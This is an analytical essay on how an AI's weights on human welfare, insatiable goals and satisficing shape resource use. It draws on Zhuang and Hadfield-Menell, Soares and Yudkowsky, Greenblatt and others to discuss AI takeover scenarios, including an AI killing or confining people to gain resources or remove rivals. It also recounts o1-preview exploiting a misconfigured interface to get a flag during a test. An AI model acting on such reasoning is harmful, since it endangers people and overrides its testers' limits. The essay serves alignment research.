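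*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a related result in which the scarce resource is time. An agent maximises its average reward per period. Its real goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state. A flawed objective also attaches a small reward to a stepping stone on the way to the goal. If the agent stays on the stepping stone, it can keep collecting the small reward and average M/20 per period. This is more than it would average by pursuing the goal and sitting through the long spell afterwards, so it never goes on to the goal.

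### What a weight of 10 per cent means

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the value it multiplies, so the choice of units can determine whether an AI that gives human welfare "10 per cent of the weight" looks after people at all.

A 10 per cent weight on people can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on how the linear aim is scaled. Suppose people have a weight of 0.1 and a linear aim has 0.9, with k at 10¹¹ watts and a budget of 10²⁶ watts. If the linear aim's value is 1 for every watt it receives, r is about 10⁻¹² and people get nothing. If its value is 1 when it receives the entire budget, each watt is worth 10⁻²⁶, r is about 10¹⁴, and the concern for people is practically at its ceiling.

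Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that decision theory normally treats a utility function as unique only up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Rescaling the whole objective is therefore harmless, but rescaling one component without adjusting its weight changes how it trades off against the others. A reply under Armstrong's post notes that a weight of 1 per cent on a reward a hundred times as large equals a weight of 100 per cent on the original.

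One remedy is to measure every value on a scale from its worst available outcome to its best, as decision analysts do, but the weights then have to change with the range of outcomes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states that an attribute with a wider range should get a larger weight, other things being equal, and reports two experiments on whether people's stated weights follow this principle. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range. Someone who says that human welfare deserves 10 per cent is giving this kind of rating, so it is doubtful that the number would mean the same thing to them at a budget of 10¹³ watts as at 10²⁶.

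Suppose an AI took such a number literally, keeping the weight at 0.9 but rescaling its linear aim every time its budget grew, so that the whole budget always counted as 1. Each watt would then count for less as R increased, and people would receive about k·ln(wₕ·R/(k·wₒ)), the same amount as with a logarithmic aim. The linear aim would become harmless even though its stated weight had not changed. Armstrong favours rescaling as a cure for goals that are too easy to advance, though he notes that every standard method introduces small distortions.

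The ratio r avoids the difficulty because if someone rescales v so that every value doubles, the weight halves and r stays the same. A useful claim about how much an AI cares about people would therefore be an exchange rate, such as how much of its other aim it would give up to take people from nothing to half of what they need.

### A weight of zero

Setting wₕ to zero makes r zero. If the competing aim is linear, this changes little, because the AI already gives people nothing when r is 1. If the competing aim is logarithmic, any positive weight leads the AI to give people something once the budget is large enough, but with a weight of zero it gives them nothing at any budget.

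Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cover this limiting case with their theorem that omitted attributes end at their minimum. In the general model, people's utility rises continuously with each attribute, and so does a cost function that limits which combinations of attributes are possible. A robot increases its incomplete objective step by step, eventually getting as close to the best value as the limits allow.

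The theorem requires only that more of each included attribute always helps, so the robot's values need not be linear or even insatiable. A saturating curve satisfies this condition because it never becomes completely flat. An AI that cared only about things with ceilings, and had 99.999 per cent of them, would still take everything from an omitted concern for the sake of the last thousandth of a per cent. The AI would have no reason to take more only if its values became exactly flat, and then it would also have no reason to give anything back.

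The cost function matters as much. It rises with every attribute, so reducing what people have always frees something for the robot to use. If people could keep something that was useless to the robot, the proof would not apply to that thing.

The lowest level may be tolerable, so reaching it may not be a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem addresses how bad the outcome can get. Their condition is, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every incomplete objective and every level of utility, optimisation will eventually take people to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

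They also identify when the condition is likely to hold. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it divided by the resources this uses. An optimiser compares the same quantity when it splits a budget. The condition holds if utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, the cost of each attribute keeps rising at some minimum rate, and every sensitivity falls steadily towards zero as its attribute grows. Diminishing returns therefore protect a concern that has a small positive weight, because the AI's other aims become less and less worth pursuing, but they make the damage worse when the AI omits the concern, because the AI goes on trading things that people badly need for things that they hardly value any more.

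Neth accepts the theorem about omitted attributes but criticises the second theorem on two grounds. The first is that its conclusion depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In his example, people value the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), which are limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and can't fall below zero. A robot that maximises only happiness ends at about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, people are worse off, because the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, they are slightly better off. The second theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

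He also objects that the condition rules out any utility function with a lower bound. This exclusion is strange because the same harm occurs with such functions. If people's utility in the example is an S-shaped function of the sum, with a floor and a ceiling, the robot still pushes the world to an extreme that people would not choose.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its lowest level and every possible world in which it is at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Given the first theorem, optimisation then eventually leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing. Basic needs seem to satisfy the condition easily. People now have food, and hardly anyone would accept a world without it in return for any quantity of art. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of worlds from better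 to worse, whereas the original condition depends on a numerical utility scale.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two solutions. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, or people could replace its objective at regular intervals, steering it towards the attributes they currently care about most. They show that combining the two can lead to the best possible outcome. Neth doubts that this would work in practice. It relies on people being able to measure the omitted attributes, which were often left out because they are hard to measure.

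*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model from objectives that omit attributes to objectives that include every attribute people care about but trade them off differently, which is much closer to reweighting. It proves that for any combination of attributes at which none can be raised without lowering another, there is an objective that rises with every attribute and has that combination as its best outcome. So if people would regard even one of these combinations as terrible, optimising some objective that contains all of their values would lead to it.

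Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. An objective can always favour more satisfaction and still choose to serve a great many meals that satisfy nobody. Likewise, in the two-value calculation, some objective of this kind would choose each possible split of R, including the one that gives people nothing. An AI with a linear aim and r at or below 1 chooses that split.

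The theorem establishes only that such objectives exist. Cross and colleagues say they have not shown how likely one is to arise, which would require knowing what objectives training tends to produce. They also allow any objective that rises with every attribute, a much wider class than changing the weights on fixed curves can produce. With a logarithmic aim, a budget of 10²⁶ watts and k at 10¹¹ watts, weights alone would lead to neglect only if the weight on people were below about a quadrillionth of the other weight. With a linear aim, the size of the budget makes no difference, and the outcome depends on whether training leaves r above 1.

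## Why an AI with mostly satiable goals may still want everything

How an AI splits a budget between people and some other aim depends on how much one more unit would still add to that aim when it already has nearly the whole budget. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI is likely to have an aim that keeps gaining from more resources, even if nearly all its goals are easy to satisfy.

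### One unsatisfied goal

The argument on the If Anyone Builds It website begins with a person who wants oxygen and also wants to make the world better. The preference for oxygen is satiable and the other isn't, so the argument concludes that together they form "an insatiable set of preferences". The sum is insatiable because if one value v has a ceiling and another value g has none, an AI could push v + g past any level by putting enough resources into g. Adding ninety-nine more satiable values would make no difference. An AI might satisfy all of them with the output of a single nuclear power plant and still use every star it could reach to increase g.

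The sum assumes that no other value falls as the AI expands. Suppose an AI gains ln(1 + y) from spending y units on an open-ended project, but also dislikes disturbing its surroundings and loses 0.01 for every unit it spends. Its total rises until y is 99 and falls after that, so it stops there even if it has more units. One insatiable component therefore makes an AI want everything only if nothing else in the objective counts against expansion strongly enough.

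The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the motivations that matter most are those that lead an AI to reject options for rogue behaviour, and that these mainly concern its actions rather than long-term outcomes. An AI with an insatiable goal could still leave other people's resources alone if it had a strong enough aversion to seizing them.

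Soares and Yudkowsky describe two reasons, besides a goal with no upper limit, why an AI might want unlimited resources. It may never be certain that it has achieved a goal, so it could always use more resources to become slightly surer. Or it may want to protect something until the end of time, so it could always build more defences, for example against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Even an AI that cared only about painting one particular car red could use extra energy to make sure the car was red and nobody could ever paint it blue.

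Unlike an open-ended goal, the goals of certainty and protection have a ceiling, because the probability that a car is red, for example, can't exceed 1. Adding them to other bounded values therefore gives a bounded total. But more resources can always raise that probability slightly, so the AI still prefers to have more.

Soares and Yudkowsky expect the AI to use only the universe's "remaining resources" for the unsatisfied preference. If the AI gives people's needs enough weight, these resources exclude whatever it uses to meet those needs, but if it has no concern for people, they include the Earth.

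They also give an analogy that supports the stronger claim of crowding out. Many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, yet both species of chimpanzee are endangered because people also want land and wood. Other wants override a real concern that would take modest resources to satisfy. But people are still short of land and wood, so they gain a lot from clearing another forest, while an AI with the output of a star may not. The people who clear forests are also often not the ones who care about chimpanzees, so nobody weighs both concerns in a single objective. The analogy fits an AI better while it is still growing and short of resources.

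### The chance that one piece in a hundred is open-ended

Yudkowsky gave a more technical version of the argument in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big*. He thinks that if training produces an uncontrolled objective "with a hundred pieces", at least one piece could probably always be satisfied slightly better with one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule). That would be enough to make the AI want a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light.

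He doesn't put a number on "probably". If each piece has a 1 per cent chance of being open-ended and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred is open-ended is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Chance per piece | 10 pieces | 100 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
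| 5% | 40% | 99% | Practically certain |

An AI's motivations probably aren't independent, because a single training process produces all of them. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes these motivations as patterns that favour actions expected to lead to a particular result. If training selects for or against open-ended patterns, it is likely to affect many of them at once.

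Suppose that in one training run out of ten, each of the hundred pieces has a 10 per cent chance of being open-ended, and that in the other nine runs none of them is. The average chance per piece is still 1 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of runs produce at least one open-ended piece. Dependence between the pieces can also raise the chance. If every run produced exactly one open-ended piece, the average would still be 1 per cent, but every AI would have one. With an average of 1 per cent per piece, the chance that an AI has at least one open-ended piece can therefore be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent.

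The number of pieces is also uncertain. One of Redwood's examples of a motivation is that opening brackets in code should be followed by closing ones. An AI could have thousands of habits like this without having any use for the Sun's output. If we counted each one as a piece with a 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, we would conclude that an insatiable goal was almost certain just because our list was longer.

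Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to include open-ended pieces because he thinks a goal that covers the AI's whole model of the world is simpler than one with an extra part that limits it in space, time and effort. This is plausible for time, since "solve this problem" doesn't include a date after which the solution stops mattering. But a goal can cover the whole world without always gaining from more resources. Eradicating smallpox would satisfy "no smallpox anywhere", though the AI might still want more resources to be more certain it had succeeded.

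A goal can also be narrow without any added limit on effort. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…*, a reply to Soares and Yudkowsky, gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves, so it plays as hard as it can but never tries to hack out of the game. Yudkowsky uses Stockfish, a leading chess program, to show that a strong player fights for every pawn by default, and that a version that gave pawns away when sure of winning would be no simpler to build. These points are compatible, because a program can fight for every pawn and still have no goals outside the game.

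AI systems that act in the real world aren't limited to a short list of legal moves. Yudkowsky's main example is a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model, which had to break into software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. A fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the flag. This is good evidence that a model may reach a goal by a route its testers didn't expect. But the goal was finite, so the episode is weak evidence that the model had an open-ended one.

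*What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), a question Jemal Young posted on the forum LessWrong, offers three guesses. Developers might train a model on open-ended tasks. They might reward it for accumulating as much as possible, with no end point and no penalty for taking longer. Or training on a bounded task might happen to produce a model with an open-ended goal. Young considers the third very unlikely, but it is closest to Yudkowsky's argument. The other two depend more on what developers choose to reward.

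In the same discussion, Young points out that developers already train models to be helpful, a goal with no obvious end, and that the models "stop just fine". Yudkowsky would call this weak evidence. He says we can't infer that someone lacks a preference they have never been able to act on, such as a friend who shows no wish to rule the universe but has never had the chance.

Yudkowsky included the technical argument "with some hesitation", because he thought people would misunderstand it and try to defeat it with something complicated. He also argues more plainly that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. This argument doesn't depend on the number of pieces, but it mainly shows that companies will select AI systems that work hard. An AI can work extremely hard on a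 finite problem, so this alone doesn't show that its own goals will have no limit.

### Certainty and defence

An AI that always wants to be more certain can demand unlimited resources and still give way easily to other values. Suppose an AI wants a car to stay red. Without any defence, someone will certainly repaint it, and each unit of defence halves the chance of failure. After d units that chance is 2⁻ᵈ, and the last unit raised the chance of success by the same amount. Ten units reduce the chance of failure to about one in a thousand, and thirty to about one in a billion, but no number of units reduces it to zero.

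If this is the AI's only goal, it takes everything. If it has 1,000 units, leaving 10 of them for people would raise the chance of failure by about 10⁻²⁹⁸. The AI gains nothing from helping people, so even this tiny increase is reason enough to keep the 10 units.

Suppose the AI also cares slightly about people. Their needs take 10 units, and each unit spent on them is worth a billionth as much to the AI as complete certainty about the car. The AI first spends 29 units on defence, since the 29th still cuts the chance of failure by nearly two in a billion. The 30th would cut it by slightly less than one in a billion, so the AI meets people's needs in full before it puts the remaining 961 units into defence. If the car mattered a million times more, the AI would spend only about 20 more units on it before meeting people's needs.

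Defence may bring slower returns than this. If spending d units on defence left a failure chance of 1/(1 + d), the AI would spend about 31,600 units defending the car before giving people anything. With a budget of 1,000 units, it would give people nothing, although a budget of a million would cover their needs with plenty left over.

People are in more danger if they threaten the goal themselves. In the example, meeting all their needs adds 10⁻⁸ to the objective, where certainty about the car counts as 1. If leaving people free raised the chance of failure by more than one in a hundred million, and the AI had no other way to reduce that risk, it would be better off without them, however few resources they used. Soares and Yudkowsky raise this possibility for people who could build a rival superintelligence. The AI could give up less by adding defences instead. If each unit of defence also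 halved the risk from people, seven units would reduce a one-in-a-million risk to below one in a hundred million.

Protecting something forever takes more resources than protecting it for a century, because the danger recurs. Suppose d units of defence leave a failure chance of 2⁻ᵈ in each century. Then 20 units keep the risk for one century below one in a million, and keeping the total risk that low for a billion years takes about 44 units in every century. The defence needed per century grows slowly with the length of protection, but if the AI uses up the units each century, it needs about 440 million in total. An AI with this goal may therefore need a very large amount of resources before it has any to spare.

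Aliens make the required defence harder to estimate, because it depends on how strong they are. Suppose the AI's chance of holding out is d/(d + e), where d is its units of defence and e is the attackers' strength. No finite amount of defence is enough against every possible attacker, but an extra unit adds at most 1/(4d) to the AI's chance, whatever e is. For an AI with a trillion units, the next one would raise that chance by less than a trillionth, so the slight concern for people in the example would still outweigh it. This would change if the stronger side always won, because one extra unit might then decide the contest.

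Young objects that the idea of an AI becoming a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far". The arithmetic suggests one reason this behaviour might be hard to observe. Once a goal is nearly certain to be met, further certainty is worth so little that almost any competing preference, such as one for finishing quickly, would make the AI stop.

### Agents that stop at good enough

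One response is to build an AI that stops once it has a good enough result. Researchers call such an agent a satisficer, and one that always seeks the best result a maximiser. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that satisficing offers little protection. His example is an agent that is satisfied once it expects at least nine paperclips, for instance because it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. It could work out a complicated plan to reach that level, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser do the planning. On average, a maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer with the same goal, so if the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is the simplest way to reach the target.

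A commenter under Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them, she gets 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects 8.5 on average, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so she would expect 9 on average. She therefore has to become a maximiser before the show starts or commit to a complete plan in advance, which has the same effect here.

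*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, in the book's supplement, illustrates this with a person who hates work and seems harmless until they see a chance to create a hard-working servant who will do everything for them. Another page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, says that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium" because they wouldn't object to building an AI that works harder or to curing themselves of laziness.

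Outside special cases like Sally's, these arguments show only that a satisficer has no reason to avoid building a maximiser. Whether it builds one depends on how it chooses among plans that are all good enough, which the definition of a satisficer leaves open. An AI may also find it as hard as people do to give a maximiser the right goals. The maximiser might then miss the target, which would give the AI a reason to do the job itself.

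Armstrong's result also depends on how the agent defines "good enough". His satisficer considers only the average number of paperclips, so it is as content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips as with a guaranteed ten. An agent that counted at most nine paperclips in any outcome would see almost no value in that gamble, and would value a machine that made endless paperclips no more than one that reliably made nine. But this agent is a maximiser with a bounded value, so it again has reason to keep making itself more certain that it has nine. Armstrong notes that it might obsessively count the paperclips it already had.

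Another commenter asked about an agent with targets for several things, since maximising one could ruin the others. Armstrong replied that an agent that wants U₁ to reach N₁ and U₂ to reach N₂ can satisfice the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂. The commenter answered that the more targets an agent has, the harder it is to find a plan that meets all of them and still neglects something people care about. An AI with a separate target for every human value would have no reason to push one below its target for the sake of another. The weights in a reweighted objective would then matter much less, but the levels of the targets would matter a great deal.

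SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise, proposes that an agent should make the expected total equal a target, whereas a satisficer would accept any expected total at or above the target. Becoming a maximiser would then be a mistake, because the agent would overshoot the target. The agent also gains nothing from further certainty, because the target concerns only the average. The project's researchers prove that an agent with an accurate model of the world can meet any such target between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve.

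An AI that meets its target on average isn't necessarily safe. The researchers describe one that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature and does so by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. To avoid such extremes, their algorithm mixes intermediate actions. In their shopping example, an agent can buy one or two packs of three apples. If its target were four apples, it could buy one pack with probability two thirds and two packs with probability one third. The average would be exactly four, although the agent would always come home with three or six. Many plans meet the same average, so the researchers want to use that freedom to choose safer ones.

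SatisfIA assumes that developers hard-code the agent's decision rule instead of letting it emerge from training. This excludes AIs that consist of a single large neural network. Soares and Yudkowsky's warning is about trained systems, so SatisfIA shows only that an agent can be content with a limited goal, and leaves open whether training would produce such an agent.

Soares and Yudkowsky predict that training an AI to be lazy would create only a "surface patch", which would not survive as the AI became more capable and modified itself. They expect this mainly because pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing it a little and then stopping. They describe the lazy-person analogy and the sum of a satisfied and an unsatisfied preference as simplifications of this deeper reason. The sum is therefore not independent support for their view,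 since it leaves open whether training will produce an insatiable component, and they rely on the claim about simplicity to answer that question.

### A parallel in ethics

A similar result appears in population ethics, which studies choices that affect who will exist. According to the Total View, a world's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, so each additional good life of the same quality adds the same amount. On other views, additional people add less and less value, or none. Someone who is unsure which view is right could multiply the value each view assigns to an option by their credence in that view (how likely they think it is to be true) and add up the results. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, examine what this method recommends when populations become very large.

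Greaves and Ord find that, for most of the main views, the option that the Total View favours eventually wins given any non-zero credence in the Total View. In one example, people can give up 0.1 per cent of the present generation's lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. Greaves and Ord assume that humanity will last another million years on average, or 10,000 generations, so the reduction in risk is worth a tenth of a generation's well-being, which is 100 times the sacrifice. The sacrifice is a loss on a view that counts only existing people, but the net gain on the Total View is 99 times as large. The Total View therefore prevails as long as the credence in it is more than about 1 per cent of the credence in the other view.

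In their example of settling other planets, the ratio is 100 million to one. They suppose that people give up 10 per cent of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Even if the present generation gave up all of its well-being, a relative credence of about one in ten million would be enough on the same figures.

Credences here are like the weights in an AI's objective, and the Total View is like a linear value. In both cases a tiny weight can decide the outcome if the amount at stake grows without limit while every competing consideration stays bounded. The same effect can also favour a smaller population. On Critical Level views, an additional life makes the world better if its well-being is above a certain level and worse if it is below. Greaves and Ord note that if the additional lives were mediocre, these views could overpower those that favour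 a larger population, much as a strong enough aversion to expansion can outweigh an insatiable goal.

The parallel with moral uncertainty is weaker for the scale of the weights. An AI's fixed objective already determines how it trades one value against another, but someone uncertain between moral views has to choose how to compare their values, and that choice can change which outcome they prefer. Greaves and Ord give an example with two populations, one with 4 people at an average well-being of 50 and one with 16 people at an average of 25. Someone with equal credence in the Total View and the Average View, which values only average well-being, would prefer the larger population if they used these numbers directly. If they multiplied the Average View's values by a million, they would prefer the smaller one. The results about extinction and settlement assume that the competing views agree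 on the value of benefits to existing people. Methods designed to give each view an equal say make it much harder for one view to overpower the others.

A person can also reject the method. Greaves and Ord say that a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun shouldn't govern anyone's decisions, and that any method that implies otherwise is mistaken. They also don't consider it unreasonable to reject the method over their results about population. An AI that maximises a fixed weighted sum would have no reason to reconsider if a tiny weight led to an outcome people found absurd.

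The parallel is weakest when resources can be divided. Greaves and Ord compare two options at a time, so each choice completely overrides the views that oppose it. They also consider cases in which a small sacrifice by the present generation makes an enormous number of future lives possible. By contrast, an AI with a vast budget and a strong enough concern for people can often meet their needs and spend the rest on its open-ended aim.

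## What it would cost to leave people enough

Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts only 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, a figure Yudkowsky uses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. That is still about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, far more than people need. He points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could live on 800 gigawatts.

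A hundred watts covers only the energy in a person's food. Heating, transport, hospitals and factories raise average use to around 2,500 watts per person today, and closer to 10,000 in the United States. The table shows what eight billion people would use at each of these levels, and at two much higher ones.

| Standard of living | Watts per person | Total watts | Share of Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output |
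|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy only | 100 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.0005% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Today's world average | 2,500 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.01% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| United States today | 10,000 | 8 × 10¹³ | 0.05% | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A hundred times the United States | 1 million | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 5% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| All the sunlight Earth receives | 22 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 100% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Even the power in the last row is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. The power in the fourth row would be hard to supply on Earth, since the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 4 °C, but an AI could build elsewhere.

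Keeping the planet as it is takes about 200,000 times as much energy as feeding the people on it. An AI that wanted to keep people alive but cared little about how they lived could do so with far fewer resources than sparing Earth would take. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, describes an AI that boils the oceans and keeps people in a shelter, or scans their brains and runs the scans on computers. He thinks preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and keeping people only as scans might use about a trillionth.

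### The man with $170 billion

Yudkowsky compares such an AI to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light would be $77.18. Arnault won't give you $77 just because he has $170 billion. Similarly, an AI that had enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere wouldn't leave a gap for Earth just because the gap was small, since it would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted.

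The comparison refutes only the claim that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would leave people alone even if it didn't care about them. Yudkowsky grants that the conclusion changes if the AI has some fondness for something on Earth that needs sunlight. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, so whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted to.

Yudkowsky then asks why the Solar System would need to be large if an AI did care about people, since 800 gigawatts is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. That objection is fair if the value the AI places on its other aim grows linearly with resources, but if it grows logarithmically, having abundant resources can make a weak concern for people strong enough to act on.

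Several readers objected to the choice of Arnault. One noted that he has given eight-figure sums to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another argued that he turns strangers away because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would take about $620 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. A third reader replied that the AI might have other claimants too, such as the earlier AI systems that led to it. About 2.2 billion claims the size of Earth's would use up all of the Sun's light. An AI could therefore refuse even a tiny request unless it cares about people in particular.

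People might instead hope to pay for their sunlight through trade. Under the law of comparative advantage, a country gains from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything. But Yudkowsky points out that the law assumes both partners go on existing. It doesn't imply that people could use Earth's sunlight to make something the AI would value more than what it could make with the same light. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

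### The price of a late start

The AI would start on Earth with much less energy than a finished Dyson sphere supplies, so comparing people's needs with the sphere's output is misleading for that early stage. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even living things would be worth burning then. He recalls, without having checked it for years, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. On the generous assumption that this holds for Earth's whole surface, the biosphere would contain as much energy as the Sun emits in less than half a millisecond. An AI with a Dyson sphere could ignore that amount, but it would last more than two centuries for an AI running on all the power people use today.

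Early resources also compound, because an AI can use them to build more machines. If people keep a fraction f of what the AI would otherwise start with, its industry needs an extra log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings to catch up. Setting aside a third of the starting resources, about the share of Earth's land that farms now cover, would delay the AI by 0.58 of a doubling. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that an economy with human-level machine intelligence could double every year or even every month. At those rates, the delay would be between 18 days and seven months.

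Such a delay matters to an AI that wants to settle other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving some of them out of reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the distance that a traveller leaving today at the speed of light could ever cover as

R = ∫ dt / a(t), from today onwards,

where a(t) is the scale of the universe compared with today. The philosopher Toby Ord has named the region within this distance the affectable universe. Anyone who leaves a year late misses the first year of the integral, which is worth one light-year. According to *A Map of the Universe*, the most distant galaxies that we could still reach have a redshift of 1.69, meaning that expansion has stretched their light to 2.69 times its original wavelength. In standard cosmology they are now roughly 16 billion light-years away. Volume grows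 with the cube of distance, so each year of delay loses about 3 parts in 16 billion of the reachable volume, or 2 parts in 10 billion. The fraction is the same for slower probes, whose range and yearly loss both shrink in proportion to their speed.

A month's delay therefore loses about 1.6 parts in 100 billion. This is within the range Christiano gave in reply to Soares, who had not put a number on the gain, when he guessed that killing people would bring an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Christiano thought keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year, and called the energy in the biosphere a "rounding error" compared with that. Greenblatt also thinks the delay is the main loss, and that it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

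In absolute terms the loss is enormous. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals sent from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, while Bostrom and colleagues' lowest figure for the number of stars a civilisation could reach is 10¹⁸. On these counts, a month's delay loses between 16 million and 30 billion stars. Even a one-second delay loses between six and 12,000, a far greater loss than leaving a gap in one Dyson sphere forever.

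How much this matters depends on the AI's other aim. If that aim is logarithmic in stars, a month's delay lowers its value by only 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, and a very weak concern for people can outweigh that. If it is linear, the AI counts every lost star in full. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts killing one person as a loss of 1 and values a star for its own use at 1,000. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion for people's sake, since killing all eight billion would be as bad as losing eight million stars. But it would accept a delay of only about 16 days on the lower count of stars, and about 11 minutes on the higher count.

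An impatient AI would also lose more by waiting. If it valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lower the total by about 0.08 per cent, which is about fifty million times the fraction of reachable volume lost in that month. Greenblatt gives impatience as one reason a very small motivation to keep people alive might not be enough, although he adds that impatient AIs would care less about taking over.

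### Rivals, wars and planning around people

People could also threaten the AI directly. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking people apart looks easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion. Carl Shulman, who agreed with most of Christiano's comment, added that several superintelligent guards per person would not use much energy compared with people's own bodies. Ten guards at 100 watts each, plus the body's own 100 watts, would use 1,100 watts per person, less than half of what people use now.

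These answers apply to an AI that has already won. Christiano accepts that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weaker AI to prevail, and he thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster adds almost nothing to what the AIs gain as a group, but it can give one of them a much larger share. If two equally strong AIs grow at the same rate and one sets aside a third of its starting resources for people, its share of the total falls from 50 per cent to 40, a loss of one fifth. If the stronger AI then wins a war, the one that made the concession loses everything. A concession that would take a few hundred-billionths of a lone AI's resources could therefore be too large a sacrifice for an AI with a rival, unless the two could agree to make it together.

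Violence would also have drawbacks for the AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that attacked people would face resistance, laws and norms, and the distrust of other AIs for preying on weaker parties, all to get raw materials that are plentiful elsewhere. Another commenter answered with Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that secretly builds a disease or tiny machines and kills everyone before anyone can respond. In that case, human resistance would barely hinder the AI. Other AIs' distrust would still be a drawback, but only if some of them were strong enough to affect it.

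Some commenters think sparing people would take far more resources than the energy figures suggest. One imagines an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival while its economy takes Earth apart. Air, food and shelter would then have to be manufactured, and would cost more than a dollar. Another argument is that an AI looking after people has to keep working out what they need and make plans that allow for them, so it loses shortcuts it could otherwise take. If this slowed all its thinking by 1 per cent, the loss would be equivalent to about 20 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

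That estimate depends on how much of the AI's activity the burden affects. An AI building around a distant star would have nobody nearby to plan for, and it could treat the inner Solar System as off limits without modelling what anyone there wanted. The argument is stronger for the early period on Earth, when nearly everything the AI did would affect people. Greenblatt raises a related worry that an AI might care slightly about people but never act on it. He notes that human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities that differ from the rest of their work, though he thinks AIs might do better.

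### A policy aim based on small costs

Bostrom and colleagues argue that policy should provide for people's needs because doing so would take only a small share of resources. In the 2018 version of their paper, one of their aims for governing superintelligence is "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. The aim is to realise a wide range of resource-satiable values once that becomes possible "using a minute fraction of total resources". It covers only values that meet little objection apart from the resources they would use, including basic welfare and income for every person, as well as community, artistic and charitable projects.

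One example of enough is a yearly income of $40,000 for everyone, plus excellent healthcare, paid for with 5 per cent of world output. With the 2018 population, the economy would have to grow 50 to 75 times larger, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. Six doublings would take around two centuries at that pace, but only six months if output doubled monthly.

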